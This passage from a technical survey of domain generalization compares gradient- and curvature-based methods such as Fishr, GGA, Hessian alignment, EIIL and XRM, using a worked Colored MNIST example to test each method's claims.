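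POGM avoids second derivatives, and Do and colleagues also present it as a way to avoid comparing every pair of environments. The first benefit is larger, because Shi and colleagues' formulation already has a shortcut for the sum over pairs.

The constraint limits what POGM can change. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the update can be zero only where $\bar h$ is zero, and averaging the copies would stop there too. In the running example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, POGM with single small steps can therefore stop only at the pooled optimum of (0.29, 0.60). Training each copy to convergence moves the stopping point only to about (0.28, 0.60). A neural network's loss has many minima, so a different path may lead to a better one, but POGM does not give an invariant minimum a better score than a spurious one.

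### Searching for agreement early in training

Ballas and Diou (2025) state this reliance on many minima explicitly in *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization*. Well-tuned training on pooled data often does as well as specialised methods, so they believe the ordinary loss already has minima that generalise well. Their method, GGA, tries to start the descent from a point that leads to one of them.

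Training starts from a pretrained network and runs normally for a number of steps, usually 100. The program then adds small random numbers to all the weights. It keeps a change if the lowest cosine similarity between any two environment gradients rises and the loss on the current batch increases by less than 0.1. Each new change is compared with the last accepted weights, so small increases in loss can add up. After 250 attempts, the program takes an ordinary gradient step and moves on to the next batch. It does this for 100 batches and then finishes with pooled training.

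Ballas and Diou justify this by arguing that if a model's internal representation doesn't depend on the environment, its expected losses and gradients should be equal in all environments. Their assumptions imply equal losses but not equal gradients. The shape-only predictor in the running example has the same loss in both environments, but its gradients differ in length because each also depends on how much adding colour would reduce the loss in that environment. A cosine test would still accept this model, but it would also accept many models that rely on colour.

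GGA cannot help in the running example, because the pooled loss has a single minimum and the final phase of training returns to it from any starting point. The toy problem in the GGA paper uses a more flexible classifier, a fourth-degree polynomial. The class depends on the horizontal coordinate, the vertical coordinate differs between environments, and the test points lie well below all the training points. In the run shown, pooled training learns a curved class boundary that fails on the test points, while GGA learns one that depends mostly on the horizontal coordinate. However, the vertical coordinate isn't correlated with the label in the training data, so the example shows a failure to extrapolate, not a spurious correlation.

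The evidence from images is more direct. Ballas and Diou tracked the average cosine between environment gradients on VLCS. During pooled training, it started high and fell as the loss went down. With GGA, it jumped during the search, between steps 100 and 200, and the gradients continued to agree after the search ended. Across five image benchmarks, accuracy with GGA was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than with pooled training.

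The gain depended on the size and timing of the random changes. On PACS, larger changes lowered accuracy, smaller ones gave about the same result as pooled training, and searching later in training worked less well. The paper gives the size as 0.0005 in some places and 0.00005 in others, which matters for reproducing the result. The search also takes a lot of computation. It makes 250 attempts for each of 100 batches, so it computes the gradients of every environment 25,000 times, while training takes 5,000 steps on most of the benchmarks.

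## Matching gradient variance and curvature

At weights that minimise the loss in every training environment, such as the pooled solution of the four-feature problem with squared error, all the environment gradients are zero, so comparing them cannot detect spurious features. The loss surfaces around that point still differ. Environment A's spurious feature is always off in environment B, so changing its weight raises A's loss but does not affect B's. Some methods therefore compare how the losses curve around a solution, or how much the gradients of individual examples vary within each environment.

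### The inconsistency score

Parascandolo and colleagues proposed a score for this kind of difference. Suppose training has ended at the weights $\theta^*$. Let $N_A^\epsilon$ contain every setting of the weights reachable from $\theta^*$ by a path along which A's loss stays within $\epsilon$ of its starting value. Judged by A's loss alone, all these settings are about as good as $\theta^*$. The score measures how bad they can be for another environment:

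$$\mathcal I^\epsilon(\theta^*)=\max_{A,B}\;\max_{\theta\in N_A^\epsilon}\;\big|L_B(\theta)-L_A(\theta^*)\big|.$$

(The original paper prints $L_A(\theta)$ in place of $L_A(\theta^*)$, but its derivation uses the form above, as does *Fishr*.)

The score has a simple form if both losses are zero at $\theta^*$ and are bowls whose axes line up with the weights. Set $\theta^*=0$ and write $a_j$ and $b_j$ for the curvatures of A's and B's losses along weight $j$. Then $L_A=\tfrac12\sum_j a_j\theta_j^2$, and likewise for B. With the substitution $u_j=\theta_j\sqrt{a_j/2}$, the condition $L_A\le\epsilon$ becomes $\sum_j u_j^2\le\epsilon$, and B's loss becomes $\sum_j (b_j/a_j)\,u_j^2$. This sum is largest when the whole allowance goes to the weight with the largest ratio. Taking the worse of the two orders gives

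$$\mathcal I^\epsilon=\epsilon\,\max_j\,\max\!\left(\frac{b_j}{a_j},\frac{a_j}{b_j}\right).$$

Suppose environment A has curvatures (0.05, 1) and environment B has (1, 0.05). The largest ratio between their curvatures on the same weight is 20, so the score is $20\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the first weight can move by 0.63 before A's loss reaches 0.01, and by then B's loss is 0.2. If both environments instead had curvatures of 0.525 on both weights, the pooled loss would be unchanged at every point, but the score would be only $\epsilon$.

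Parascandolo and colleagues also give an upper bound on the score, $2\epsilon$ times the squared ratio of two determinants, but the constant is too small. For a single weight with curvatures of 0.05 and 1, the bound is $11\epsilon$, while the true score is $20\epsilon$. Replacing the 2 with a 4 makes the bound correct.

*Fishr* extends the score to minima where the losses aren't zero. For small $\epsilon$, the score is then the maximum, over ordered pairs of environments, of the gap between their losses at $\theta^*$ plus the curvature term. The derivation still requires $\theta^*$ to be a minimum in every environment.

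Curvature can favour one solution over another only if it changes with the weights. In the running example with a squared-error loss, it doesn't. Each environment's Hessian has 1s on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries equal to half the colour correlation, which makes them 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B. The largest curvature ratio between the two environments is therefore 1.17 for both the shape-only predictor and the one that relies on colour. Curvature can change with the weights under a logistic loss or in a network that learns its own features.

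### Comparing the spread of single-example gradients

Computing a network's Hessian is expensive. The method that Ramé, Dancette and Cord proposed in *Fishr*, also called Fishr, uses the within-environment variance of the gradients as a substitute. If $g_e^i$ is the gradient of example $i$ in environment $e$ and $g_e$ is the average over its $n_e$ examples, the variance on each weight is

$$v_e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_i\,(g_e^i-g_e)^2,$$

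with the square taken entry by entry. Fishr penalises differences between these variances:

$$\min_\theta\;\bar L(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1E\sum_e\|v_e-\bar v\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar v$ is their average over the environments. Two environments can pass this test with very different average gradients, so the penalty is not a stricter version of IGA's.

In the running example with colour correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the average gradients at the pooled optimum are small, with entries of at most 0.085. The variance of the gradient on the colour weight is 0.33 in A and 0.53 in B. These figures are calculated from the example's settings. Because single images are noisy, the gap in variance and the gap in averages both need about 120 images per environment to reach twice their standard errors, even though the gap in variance looks much clearer.

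### From gradient variance to the Hessian

The argument that gradient variance can stand in for curvature has several steps, each with its own assumptions.

If the average gradient is zero, the variance of the single-example gradients equals their mean square. For a loss that is a negative log-likelihood, such as cross-entropy, these mean squares are the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix, which averages the products of gradient entries over the training examples. The average gradient must be zero in each environment separately, but pooled training guarantees only that the average over all environments is zero.

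The next step is to replace the empirical Fisher matrix with the true one. The true matrix uses labels drawn at random from the model's predictions, whereas the empirical one uses the labels in the data. The two matrices are equal if the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that this step is not fully justified in theory and is valid only under strong assumptions.

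The true Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian, and equals it for a linear classifier on fixed features with cross-entropy loss. Fishr keeps only the diagonal, on the grounds that Hessians are mostly diagonal late in training.

To check the result, Ramé and colleagues trained a network on the pooled Colored MNIST environments and compared the gradient variances with the diagonal of the Hessian. The cosine similarity was above 0.99999 for the classifier's weights and above 0.996 for all the weights. However, cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so it would still be 1 if every variance in one environment were 60% too large.

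The running example shows why size matters. If we train its model on the pooled data with a logistic loss instead of squared error, the score sets the probability of each label. The model's probabilities then match the label frequencies in the pooled data, but not in A or B.

| | Environment A | Environment B | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared gradient, either weight | 0.083 | 0.135 | 0.109 |
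| Diagonal of the Hessian, either weight | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.109 |

The approximation is exact for the pooled data but fails in each environment. The mean squared gradient is 61% larger in B, while the curvature is only 8% larger. Colour is less reliable in B, so a model that relies on it makes more errors there, which makes the gradients larger. The second step assumes that predictions match label frequencies, and a spurious feature violates this assumption. Fishr can still detect such a feature, but mostly through differences in error.

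Fishr's penalty can also be zero when the curvatures differ. In the four-feature problem with squared error, the only errors left at the pooled solution come from examples that are the same in both environments. The gradient variances therefore match and the penalty is zero, although the curvature along A's spurious weight is 0.4 in A and 0 in B.

With the usual logistic loss, Fishr solves this problem in practice. Ramé and colleagues report 93% accuracy in both training and testing, compared with 57% test accuracy for pooled training. The model still uses the two spurious features active in training, with a weight of 1.2 on each and 2.0 on the invariant feature.

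### How Fishr equalises losses

For a binary classifier that predicts a probability $\hat y$ for a label $y$ of 0 or 1, the gradient on the bias, the constant added to the classifier's score, is $\hat y-y$. The mean square of this gradient is the mean squared prediction error, so matching it across environments, as Fishr's penalty does, makes the errors equal. The gradient on the weight for feature $z_k$ is $(\hat y-y)z_k$, and its mean square is the mean squared error weighted by $z_k^2$. If $z_k$ is always 0 or 1, matching this quantity equalises the total squared error on examples where $z_k=1$.

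Fishr is therefore close to an earlier method, risk extrapolation (V-REx), which penalises differences between the environments' average losses. Ramé and colleagues describe Fishr as a version of V-REx that adapts to the features. Strictly, this holds for the gradients' mean squares, whereas Fishr uses their variances, which equal the mean squares only where the average gradients are zero.

In the running example, both features are always +1 or −1, so with squared error the mean squared gradient on either weight is exactly twice the loss. The difference between the losses is

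$$L_A-L_B=0.1\,w_2\,(w_1-2),$$

which is zero if the model ignores colour. (It is also zero at a shape weight of 2, where the pooled loss is at least 1.5.) A penalty on mean squares with $\lambda=100$ gives weights of (0.50, 0.05), close to the shape-only predictor, and a test accuracy of 75%. With variances, the same $\lambda$ gives (0.99, 0.06), because that penalty pulls the shape weight towards 2, as IGA's does, but the accuracy is the same. The Hessians never change, so all of the improvement comes from matching errors.

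Equal losses are a sensible target here because a quarter of the labels are flipped in each environment. If one environment had noisier labels or blurrier digits, even the shape-only predictor would have unequal losses, and the penalty would push the model away from that predictor.

### Why Fishr uses only the classifier layer

On large networks, Ramé and colleagues apply the penalty only to the final layer, the linear classifier that turns features into class scores. They do this mainly to save memory, because Fishr needs a separate gradient for every example, and they could not store these for all the weights of a ResNet-50, a standard image network. Applied only to the final layer, the penalty adds 2.7% to training time on PACS and 6.5% on DomainNet, which has 345 classes.

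They also give reasons to prefer this restriction. The classifier's gradients depend on the features it receives, so the penalty still influences the earlier layers. Those layers may need to treat photographs and sketches differently, and forcing them to treat both alike could do harm. The earlier layers also have so many more weights that they would dominate the sum.

An experiment with IGA's penalty on Office-Home supports the second reason. Accuracy was 66.4% with pooled training, 56.9% with the penalty applied to all the weights, and 67.2% with it applied only to the classifier. Ramé and colleagues could not run the same comparison for Fishr.

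### Fishr on Colored MNIST

For Colored MNIST, Ramé and colleagues reused the network and settings that Arjovsky's group had tuned for IRM and replaced only the penalty. The penalty's weight stays low for 190 epochs, while the network learns features that predict the label, and then jumps to about 91,000. The results are averages over ten runs. The last column uses test images without colour.

| | Training | Test | Grayscale test |
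|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, classifier only | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, all but the classifier | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

Fishr outperformed IRM even though the settings were chosen for IRM, so the comparison is fairly strong. But the model with the best test score is not the most invariant one. A network that ignored colour would be about equally accurate in training and at test, because the share of flipped labels is the same in both. In the last row, test accuracy is eight points higher than training accuracy, so the network must still use colour, in the direction opposite to the training correlation. This helps at test, where the colour correlation is reversed, but the advantage disappears on grayscale images.

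When the penalty weight jumped, the environments' losses, gradient variances and Hessian diagonals all moved closer together. At the end of training, the squared distance between the Hessian diagonals was 0.00027, compared with 0.29 after pooled training. Ramé and colleagues see this as confirmation that Fishr aligns curvature. But a model that ignored colour would have similar values of all three in both environments however it was trained, so it is unclear from this result which of the three matters.

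Another experiment removed the label noise, so that digit shape predicted the label perfectly. Test accuracy was 91.8% for pooled training, 82.2% for IRM, and 95.3% for both V-REx and Fishr applied to the classifier. V-REx and Fishr also had identical scores on grayscale images, as one would expect if Fishr mainly matches losses here. In the version with label noise, adding the off-diagonal entries of the gradient covariance didn't help. Test accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 69.5% for the variances alone.

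Pooled training ended in a flatter region of the loss than Fishr did, yet generalised far worse. Flatness alone therefore can't explain Fishr's result.

### Gradient means against gradient variances

To compare matching gradient averages with matching gradient variances, Ramé and colleagues added IGA's penalty to Fishr's code and tested both penalties on Colored MNIST in DomainBed, a benchmark suite that trains with smaller batches. The figures below are test accuracies in the environment with reversed colour, with both penalties applied only to the classifier. Pooled training reached 28.7%.

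| | Penalty from the start | Penalty after a warm-up | Warm-up and moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA (averages) | 29.3% | 31.8% | 50.0% |
| Fishr (variances) | 29.5% | 34.0% | 58.9% |
| Both | not reported | not reported | 66.3% |

Matching gradient variances worked better than matching gradient means, and matching both worked best. But the largest gains came from the moving average, which estimates each statistic over many batches. Without it, batch noise mostly hides the small difference between the training environments. V-REx, which compares only losses, reached 55.2% without a moving average and 59.9% with one, so Fishr's more detailed statistics gave no advantage over it on this task.

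These figures also depend on choosing the settings with data from the test environment. When Ramé and colleagues chose the settings with data from the training environments instead, every version scored about 10%.

On Office-Home, where the environments differ in visual style, Fishr reached 68.2% accuracy, IGA's penalty 67.2% and V-REx 65.5%, all with the moving average. Combining Fishr and IGA gave 68.3%. Matching losses alone, as V-REx does, doesn't account for Fishr's result there. But nobody has identified a spurious feature in those images, so the gain is not direct evidence about spurious correlations.

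### Aligning Hessians directly

Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, estimate the classifier's Hessian instead of using the gradient variance as a substitute. Their argument starts from the transfer measure, which asks how much worse a nearly optimal classifier for a source environment $S$ can be in a target environment $T$:

$$T(S\|T)=\sup_{\theta}\;\big[L_T(\theta)-L_T^*\big]-\big[L_S(\theta)-L_S^*\big].$$

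The supremum covers all classifiers whose source loss is within $\delta_S$ of its minimum $L_S^*$, and $L_T^*$ is the lowest target loss among them.

To bound it, Hemati and colleagues assume that both losses have the same minimiser $\theta^*$ and are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction. Every classifier in the set is then within a distance $\delta$ of $\theta^*$, where $\delta^2=2\delta_S/\mu$. (The paper prints $\delta$ without the square, but its proof requires it.) Both gradients are zero at $\theta^*$, so near it only the curvatures can differ:

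$$T(S\|T)\le\tfrac12\,\delta^2\,\|H_T-H_S\|_2+o(\delta^2).$$

The norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference, and the last term is negligible for small $\delta$. For curvatures of (0.05, 1) and (1, 0.05) with $\delta_S=0.01$, the bound is 0.19. This equals the true value, because the target loss can rise by 0.2 while the source loss rises by 0.01.

This bound does not need diagonal Hessians, unlike the formula for the inconsistency score, but it assumes that the environments share a minimiser, which is a serious restriction. In the running example, the best weights are (0.21, 0.71) in A and (0.21, −0.71) in the test environment, so the bound applies only after the network has stopped passing colour to the classifier, which is what the method is supposed to achieve.

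The training objective penalises differences between the environments' Hessians and, separately, between their average gradients. Hemati and colleagues avoid computing full Hessians in two ways. One method, the Hessian-gradient product (HGP), compares the vectors $H_e g_e$, which take two rounds of backpropagation. These vectors shrink to zero along with the gradients, so the method loses its signal near convergence. The other, named after the statistician Hutchinson, estimates the diagonal of the Hessian from random vectors $r$ with entries of +1 and −1:

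$$\operatorname{diag}(H_e)=\mathbb E_r\big[r\odot(H_e r)\big].$$

The off-diagonal entries cancel on average because the signs are independent. With 100 random vectors per environment, training on Colored MNIST took about four times as long as pooled training, compared with 1.7 times for Fishr.

On Colored MNIST, again with the settings tuned for IRM, HGP reached 69.4% test accuracy and the Hutchinson version reached 74.0%, close to the 75% limit for predicting from shape alone. But the Hutchinson version's training accuracy was only 61.7%. As with Fishr applied to all but the classifier, this gap means the network uses colour in reverse, so the high test accuracy is weaker evidence of invariance than it seems.

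Hemati and colleagues also built a harder version in which 95% of each environment's images come from one class. The Hutchinson version scored highest at 47.7%, followed by Fishr at 35.5% and V-REx at 35.1%. All three are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

A direct test of the transfer argument is to search within a fixed distance of the trained classifier for weights that make the losses of two environments as different as possible. On PACS and Office-Home, classifiers trained with either Hessian method lost little accuracy under this search.

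### Does curvature explain the results?

One reason for doubt is that, with cross-entropy, the classifier's Hessian depends on the predicted probabilities and features but not on the true labels. A change in the correlation between colour and label therefore affects the Hessian only indirectly, through how often each combination of features occurs. This is why the curvatures in the logistic version of the running example differ by only 8%. The gradients do depend on the labels, and Hemati and colleagues' objective aligns both gradients and Hessians.

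On PACS, with sketches as the test environment, accuracy was 77.0% with gradient alignment alone, 79.4% with Hessian alignment alone and 81.4% with both. This favours matching curvature over matching gradients, but the result comes from one held-out environment, and the change from photographs to sketches mostly affects how the images look. Hessian alignment also makes features more similar across environments, which could help with such a change even if the transfer bound doesn't explain the gain.

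In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to several training environments. Their bound for a shared minimiser depends on the largest difference between the Hessians of any two training environments, so it requires no target data. Their bound for the case without a shared minimiser also depends on differences between gradients. Their method calculates the classifier's gradients and Hessians exactly, without random vectors or repeated backpropagation, and they report that it matches the accuracy of the best existing methods.

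Chen and colleagues assume that the target environment is a mixture of the training environments. They defend this by noting that mixtures of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution, but the training environments are few and fixed. Mixing environments with colour correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 can only give a correlation between those values, which excludes the test environment of Colored MNIST, where the correlation is reversed.

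Researchers also disagree about what Fishr aligns. Chen and colleagues classify it as a Hessian-matching method, while Hemati and colleagues say it matches losses and feature-weighted losses, but none of the quantities in the Hessian. The running example supports the second description. *Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2024) adopts both descriptions, using the classifier's gradient variances to match the Hessians and losses of two datasets. Do and colleagues criticise Fishr for causing gradients to fluctuate between environments. However, they describe its penalty as a distance between the environment gradients themselves, which is IGA's penalty, and the angles they plot are for Fish and pooled training, not Fishr.

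## Tracing disagreement to features and examples

Investigators cannot tell from a gradient conflict on a weight which feature, if any, caused it. If the gradients from two hospitals disagree, the cause could be the scanner, the patients' ages or chance. To investigate, they can change one feature of the inputs and see whether the disagreement goes away, or find and inspect the examples that produce it.

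### Shuffling one feature at a time

Parascandolo and colleagues knew which two coordinates in their spirals dataset held the spiral and which 32 held the shortcut, so they could change one feature without changing the other. They computed the average gradient of a randomly initialised network with three hidden layers on data from 16 environments. Then they computed the gradient on two altered copies of the data. In one, they shuffled the spiral coordinates among the examples, so that only the shortcuts still carried information about the label. In the other, they shuffled the shortcut coordinates instead. Correlating each of these gradients with the original, weight by weight, shows how much of the original comes from each feature.

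Without a mask, the correlation with the spiral gradient was about 0.4. The spirals contributed to the average gradient, but less than the shortcuts did. As the mask's threshold rose, the correlation with the shortcut gradient fell, and near a threshold of 1 most of the surviving entries carried signal from the spirals. As a control, Parascandolo's group reversed the mask to keep the entries on which environments disagreed, and the correlation with the spiral gradient dropped more sharply. The group repeated the test with ten random initialisations.

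This is direct evidence that sign agreement can pick out an invariant feature inside a network, but the dataset suits a sign test unusually well, and the network had not yet learned anything.

The running example, with colour correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, shows that the effect of shuffling a feature depends on the weights at which the gradients are computed. At zero weights, shuffling colour within each environment leaves gradients of (−0.5, 0) in both, and shuffling shape leaves (0, −0.8) in A and (0, −0.6) in B. These two parts add up to the original gradients, but at the pooled optimum the corresponding parts do not. Shuffling colour there produces a colour gradient of +0.60 in both environments, compared with −0.085 and +0.085 before shuffling, because the model still relies on colour, which no longer predicts the label.

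A trained model therefore needs a slightly different test, of the disagreement instead of the gradient itself. The figures below, calculated from the example's settings, give the between-environment variance before and after shuffling.

| Data | At zero weights | At the pooled optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0100 | 0.0082 |
| Colour shuffled | 0 | 0 |
| Shape shuffled | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Shuffling colour removes the disagreement at both points, but shuffling shape does not. The shuffling test works even at the pooled optimum, where a sign test would reject both features. Parascandolo and colleagues did not run this version, and the calculation covers only a linear model with exact gradients. Photographs have no background coordinate to shuffle, so someone has to cut out the animals and paste them onto other backgrounds.

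### Why the first layer is easier to read

In the first layer of a network, each weight connects one input variable to one hidden unit. The gradient on the weight from input $j$ to unit $k$ in environment $e$ is the average of a product,

$$\mathbb E_e[\delta_k\,x_j],$$

where $x_j$ is the input and $\delta_k$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the total input to the unit. If $x_j$ is a patient's age, all the weights leaving it concern age. This is why CGLearn applies its test only in the first layer. In later layers, the output of another hidden unit takes the place of $x_j$, and that output usually depends on many inputs at once.

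A network with a single hidden unit shows the difference. Let its score be $v\,(a_1x_1+a_2x_2)$, with $a_1=a_2=1$ and $v$ positive but close to zero, and let colour's correlations be 0.8 in A and −0.4 in B. The gradients on the input weight for colour have opposite signs in the two environments, as they should. The gradient on the output weight $v$ is the sum of the shape and colour entries, about −1.3 in A and −0.1 in B. Both are negative, so a sign test would pass this weight even though the hidden unit gives colour and shape equal weight.

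Even in the first layer, $\delta_k$ depends on all the inputs, so the gradients for an invariant feature such as shape can conflict across environments at the pooled optimum.

### Splitting the gradient kernel

A different approach is to divide the inner product itself into a part for each feature. Write $h(x)$ for the model's score on input $x$. The gradient kernel, or neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the score's gradients on two inputs:

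$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta h(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta h(x').$$

The kernel measures how much a small training step that raises the score on $x'$ also raises the score on $x$. To get the inner product of two environment gradients, we multiply the kernel value for each pair of examples, one from each environment, by both examples' loss derivatives, then average over all such pairs. Splitting the kernel therefore also splits the agreement between environments.

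Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive such a split from one assumption. They suppose that the network consists of two subnetworks whose scores add up. One receives only the core part of the input, such as the bird, and the other only the spurious part, such as the background, and they share no weights. The gradient is then a list in two blocks, one per subnetwork. An inner product adds up over the blocks, so

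$$K(x,x')=K_c(x,x')+K_s(x,x').$$

The linear model in the running example meets this assumption. At zero weights, with colour correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the inner product of 0.73 is the sum of 0.25 from shape and 0.48 from colour. If B's colour correlation is −0.4 instead, the parts are 0.25 and −0.32, and the total is −0.07. The split shows that the conflict comes from colour, which can't be seen from the total alone.

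But this argument nearly assumes its conclusion. The assumption fails for the network with one hidden unit, because both features pass through the weight $v$. That network's kernel contains the cross terms $a_1a_2(x_1x_2'+x_2x_1')$, which depend on both features. With correlations of 0.8 and −0.4, these terms raise the inner product from −0.07 to +0.13. Ordinary image networks also pass the whole image through shared layers, so there is no reason to expect their cross terms to vanish.

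Fazla and Hashemi use the split to ask which feature a network learns first. They simplify further, so that the core part always indicates the right label and each part has a single strength, $\beta^c$ or $\beta^s$. If a share $\alpha$ of the examples have a background that matches the label, the core subnetwork's score initially moves towards the label at a rate of $\beta^c/2$, and the spurious subnetwork's score moves towards the background's label at a rate of $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)/2$. The factor $2\alpha-1$ is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. When

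$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c,$$

the loss on the mismatched examples at first rises while the loss on the others falls.

The evidence is mixed. The researchers checked the condition on a linear model with inputs $\beta^c y$ and $\beta^s a$, where $a$ is the label that the background suggests, and reported that behaviour changed where the theory predicts. But the model's kernel strengths are the squares of $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$, so the theory predicts a change at a different point from the one they compared with. The Waterbirds result is more useful. They gave a network trained on whole pictures either the bird or the background alone, and its scores settled much sooner for backgrounds than for birds. This test requires only pictures that can be separated into parts, not separate subnetworks.

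### Finding hidden groups from single-example gradients

The methods described so far require a candidate feature, and comparing environments also requires environment labels. Many datasets have neither. For these, researchers look for groups of examples whose gradients point in different directions, then use those groups to identify the feature.

The most literal way to trace disagreement to examples is to compute a gradient for each one and cluster the gradients. In the running example, images of the same kind have identical gradients, so the dataset reduces to four points. The table, again calculated from the example's settings, pools environments A and B and drops the environment labels. Its last column shows how much each image contributes to the slope in the IRM penalty.

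| Matches the label | Share of images | Gradient at zero weights | Gradient at the pooled optimum | Slope at the pooled optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 64% | (−1, −1) | (−0.11, −0.11) | −0.10 |
| Shape only | 11% | (−1, +1) | (−1.31, +1.31) | +0.40 |
| Colour only | 21% | (+1, −1) | (+0.69, −0.69) | −0.21 |
| Neither | 4% | (+1, +1) | (+1.89, +1.89) | +1.68 |

Four clusters would recover the four kinds of image exactly. With two clusters, the result depends on when the gradients are measured. At zero weights, the best split, meaning the one with the smallest squared distances within clusters, separates images by whether shape matches the label. Shape fails to match only when the label is wrong, so this split finds the flipped labels but gives no information about colour. At the pooled optimum, the best split isolates the 11% of images where shape matches the label and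 colour doesn't, which a colour-based model gets wrong even though their labels are correct. Separating all the colour mismatches from the rest is nearly as good.

Clustering finds the largest differences between gradients, whatever their source. The algorithm can't distinguish a cluster of mislabelled images from a cluster of images of cows on sand, so a person has to inspect them.

### Environment inference

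*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses a criterion closer to the purpose. IRM starts with known environments and looks for a model whose slope is zero in each of them. The paper's method, EIIL, instead starts with a trained reference model and looks for the division of the data into two environments that maximizes the IRM penalty, where the model most violates invariance. A second training run then uses these environments as if someone had recorded them.

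The contributions in the table's slope column add up to zero over the whole dataset, so the search finds the largest violation by putting all the positive ones in one environment and all the negative ones in the other. The positive ones come from the images where colour doesn't match the label. With squared error, an image contributes $z(z-1)$, where $z$ is the score multiplied by the label. This is positive for every misclassified image and negative for every correctly classified one, unless the score overshoots the label. In this example, the partition that most violates invariance therefore separates the images the model misclassifies from those it classifies correctly.

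The inferred environments separate colour from shape better than the original ones. Colour's correlation with the label is +1 in one inferred environment and −1 in the other, while shape's is 0.5 in both. The AND-mask, which failed on the original environments, would now block colour and end at the shape-only predictor. Pooled training with equal weight on the two inferred environments would also end there, because colour's average correlation would be zero.

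This depends on the reference model relying on colour. If the reference model used shape alone, its mistakes would be the images with flipped labels. The inferred environments would have shape correlations of +1 and −1 and a colour correlation of 0.7 in both, so a second training run would discard shape and keep colour.

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that the weak point of EIIL and similar methods is the reference model, which has to learn only the spurious feature. Its training must stop at the right moment, and finding that moment requires a validation set with known environments. Results on Waterbirds are usually reported as worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies worst. Pezeshki and colleagues list EIIL at 78.7% with such a validation set and 64.5% without one, which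 is below the 70.4% they report for pooled training. Fazla and Hashemi list EIIL at 77.2% and mark it as using no group labels, so published comparisons differ on how much group information EIIL needs to reach that level of accuracy.

### Environments from the mistakes of twin networks

XRM (cross-risk minimisation) does not use the validation set. It splits the training data at random into two halves and trains one network on each. Each example is then new to one of the networks, and if that network gets it wrong, it has failed to generalise. A network tested on its own training data could get the example right by having memorised the answer.

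With ordinary training, each twin would still classify many of the unusual examples correctly. To make the twins get more of them wrong, XRM may replace an example's label at each step with the prediction of the twin that did not train on it. For two classes, the probability of a replacement is $2p-1$, where $p$ is that twin's confidence in its prediction. A prediction made with 90% confidence therefore replaces the label 80% of the time, and one made with 50% confidence never does. If the twins have started to classify birds by background, they relabel the waterbirds on land as landbirds, and each then trains on labels that match the background more closely.

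After training, XRM compares the twins' predictions with the original labels. Examples that either twin gets wrong go into one environment and the rest into the other. XRM chooses the training settings that give the most changed labels at the end of training. On Waterbirds, almost all the changes were in the two smallest groups, where bird and background don't match. Removing either the held-out halves or the relabelling made the method fail.

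Pezeshki and colleagues gave these environments to GroupDRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst-performing group. The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over ten runs. Without environment labels, GroupDRO used the classes as its groups.

| | No environment labels | Human labels | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.7% | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 10.0% | 10.2% | 69.5% |
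| Backgrounds in ImageNet | 78.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% |

On Waterbirds, XRM's labels provide most of the benefit of human labels, though how much depends partly on the second-stage method. A method that discards data until the groups are equal in size reached 86.7% with human labels but only 76.3% with XRM's. BAM, which also uses no environment labels, does better than XRM on this dataset, reaching 89.1% in the same comparison.

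The Colored MNIST row closely matches the running example. Colour helps in both recorded environments, so a method that minimises the worse of the two losses ends at B's optimum of (0.35, 0.49), which is 10% accurate in the test environment. XRM instead separated the digits in minority colours from the rest. With those groups, the same method would end at the shape-only predictor, whose accuracy is limited to 75%.

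Pezeshki's group also ran XRM on CIFAR-10, which has no recorded environments, and looked at samples that the twins classified correctly and samples they misclassified. The misclassified planes and deer differed from the others in background colour. The method helped the group find a feature that nobody had specified, though they judged the difference by eye.

Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can work in general. They describe two versions of Colored MNIST whose pooled data are indistinguishable, although the invariant feature is shape in one and colour in the other. XRM relies on the invariant feature being the harder one to learn. When it is the easier one, training on the pooled data works well, and XRM steers the second stage away from the invariant feature.

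A list of mistakes also mixes two kinds of difficulty, since a bird may be hard to recognise or may appear against a background that is unusual for its class. Fazla and Hashemi separate the two by training two networks in sequence. The first is trained with more weight on examples it already classifies easily, so it relies mainly on the spurious feature. The second is trained with the first network's log-probabilities added to its own output scores, so it learns what the first did not. An example's average loss under the first network measures the difficulty due to the background, and its average loss under the second measures the difficulty of recognising the bird. On the 100 Waterbirds images that were hardest for the second network, its difficulty scores had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with those from a network trained on birds without backgrounds.

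### Weighting groups by their inner products

Once groups exist, recorded or inferred, their gradients can also decide how much each one counts in training. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2022), in *Focus on the Common Good*, give more weight to groups whose gradients help the others. In its basic form, the rule multiplies the weight $\alpha_e$ of each group by a factor that grows with its inner products:

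$$\alpha_e\;\leftarrow\;\alpha_e\,\exp\Big(\eta_\alpha\; g_e\cdot\sum_f g_f\Big),$$

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The constant $\eta_\alpha$ sets how fast they change. The inner product with the sum is, to first order, the fall in total loss from a step on group $e$ alone.

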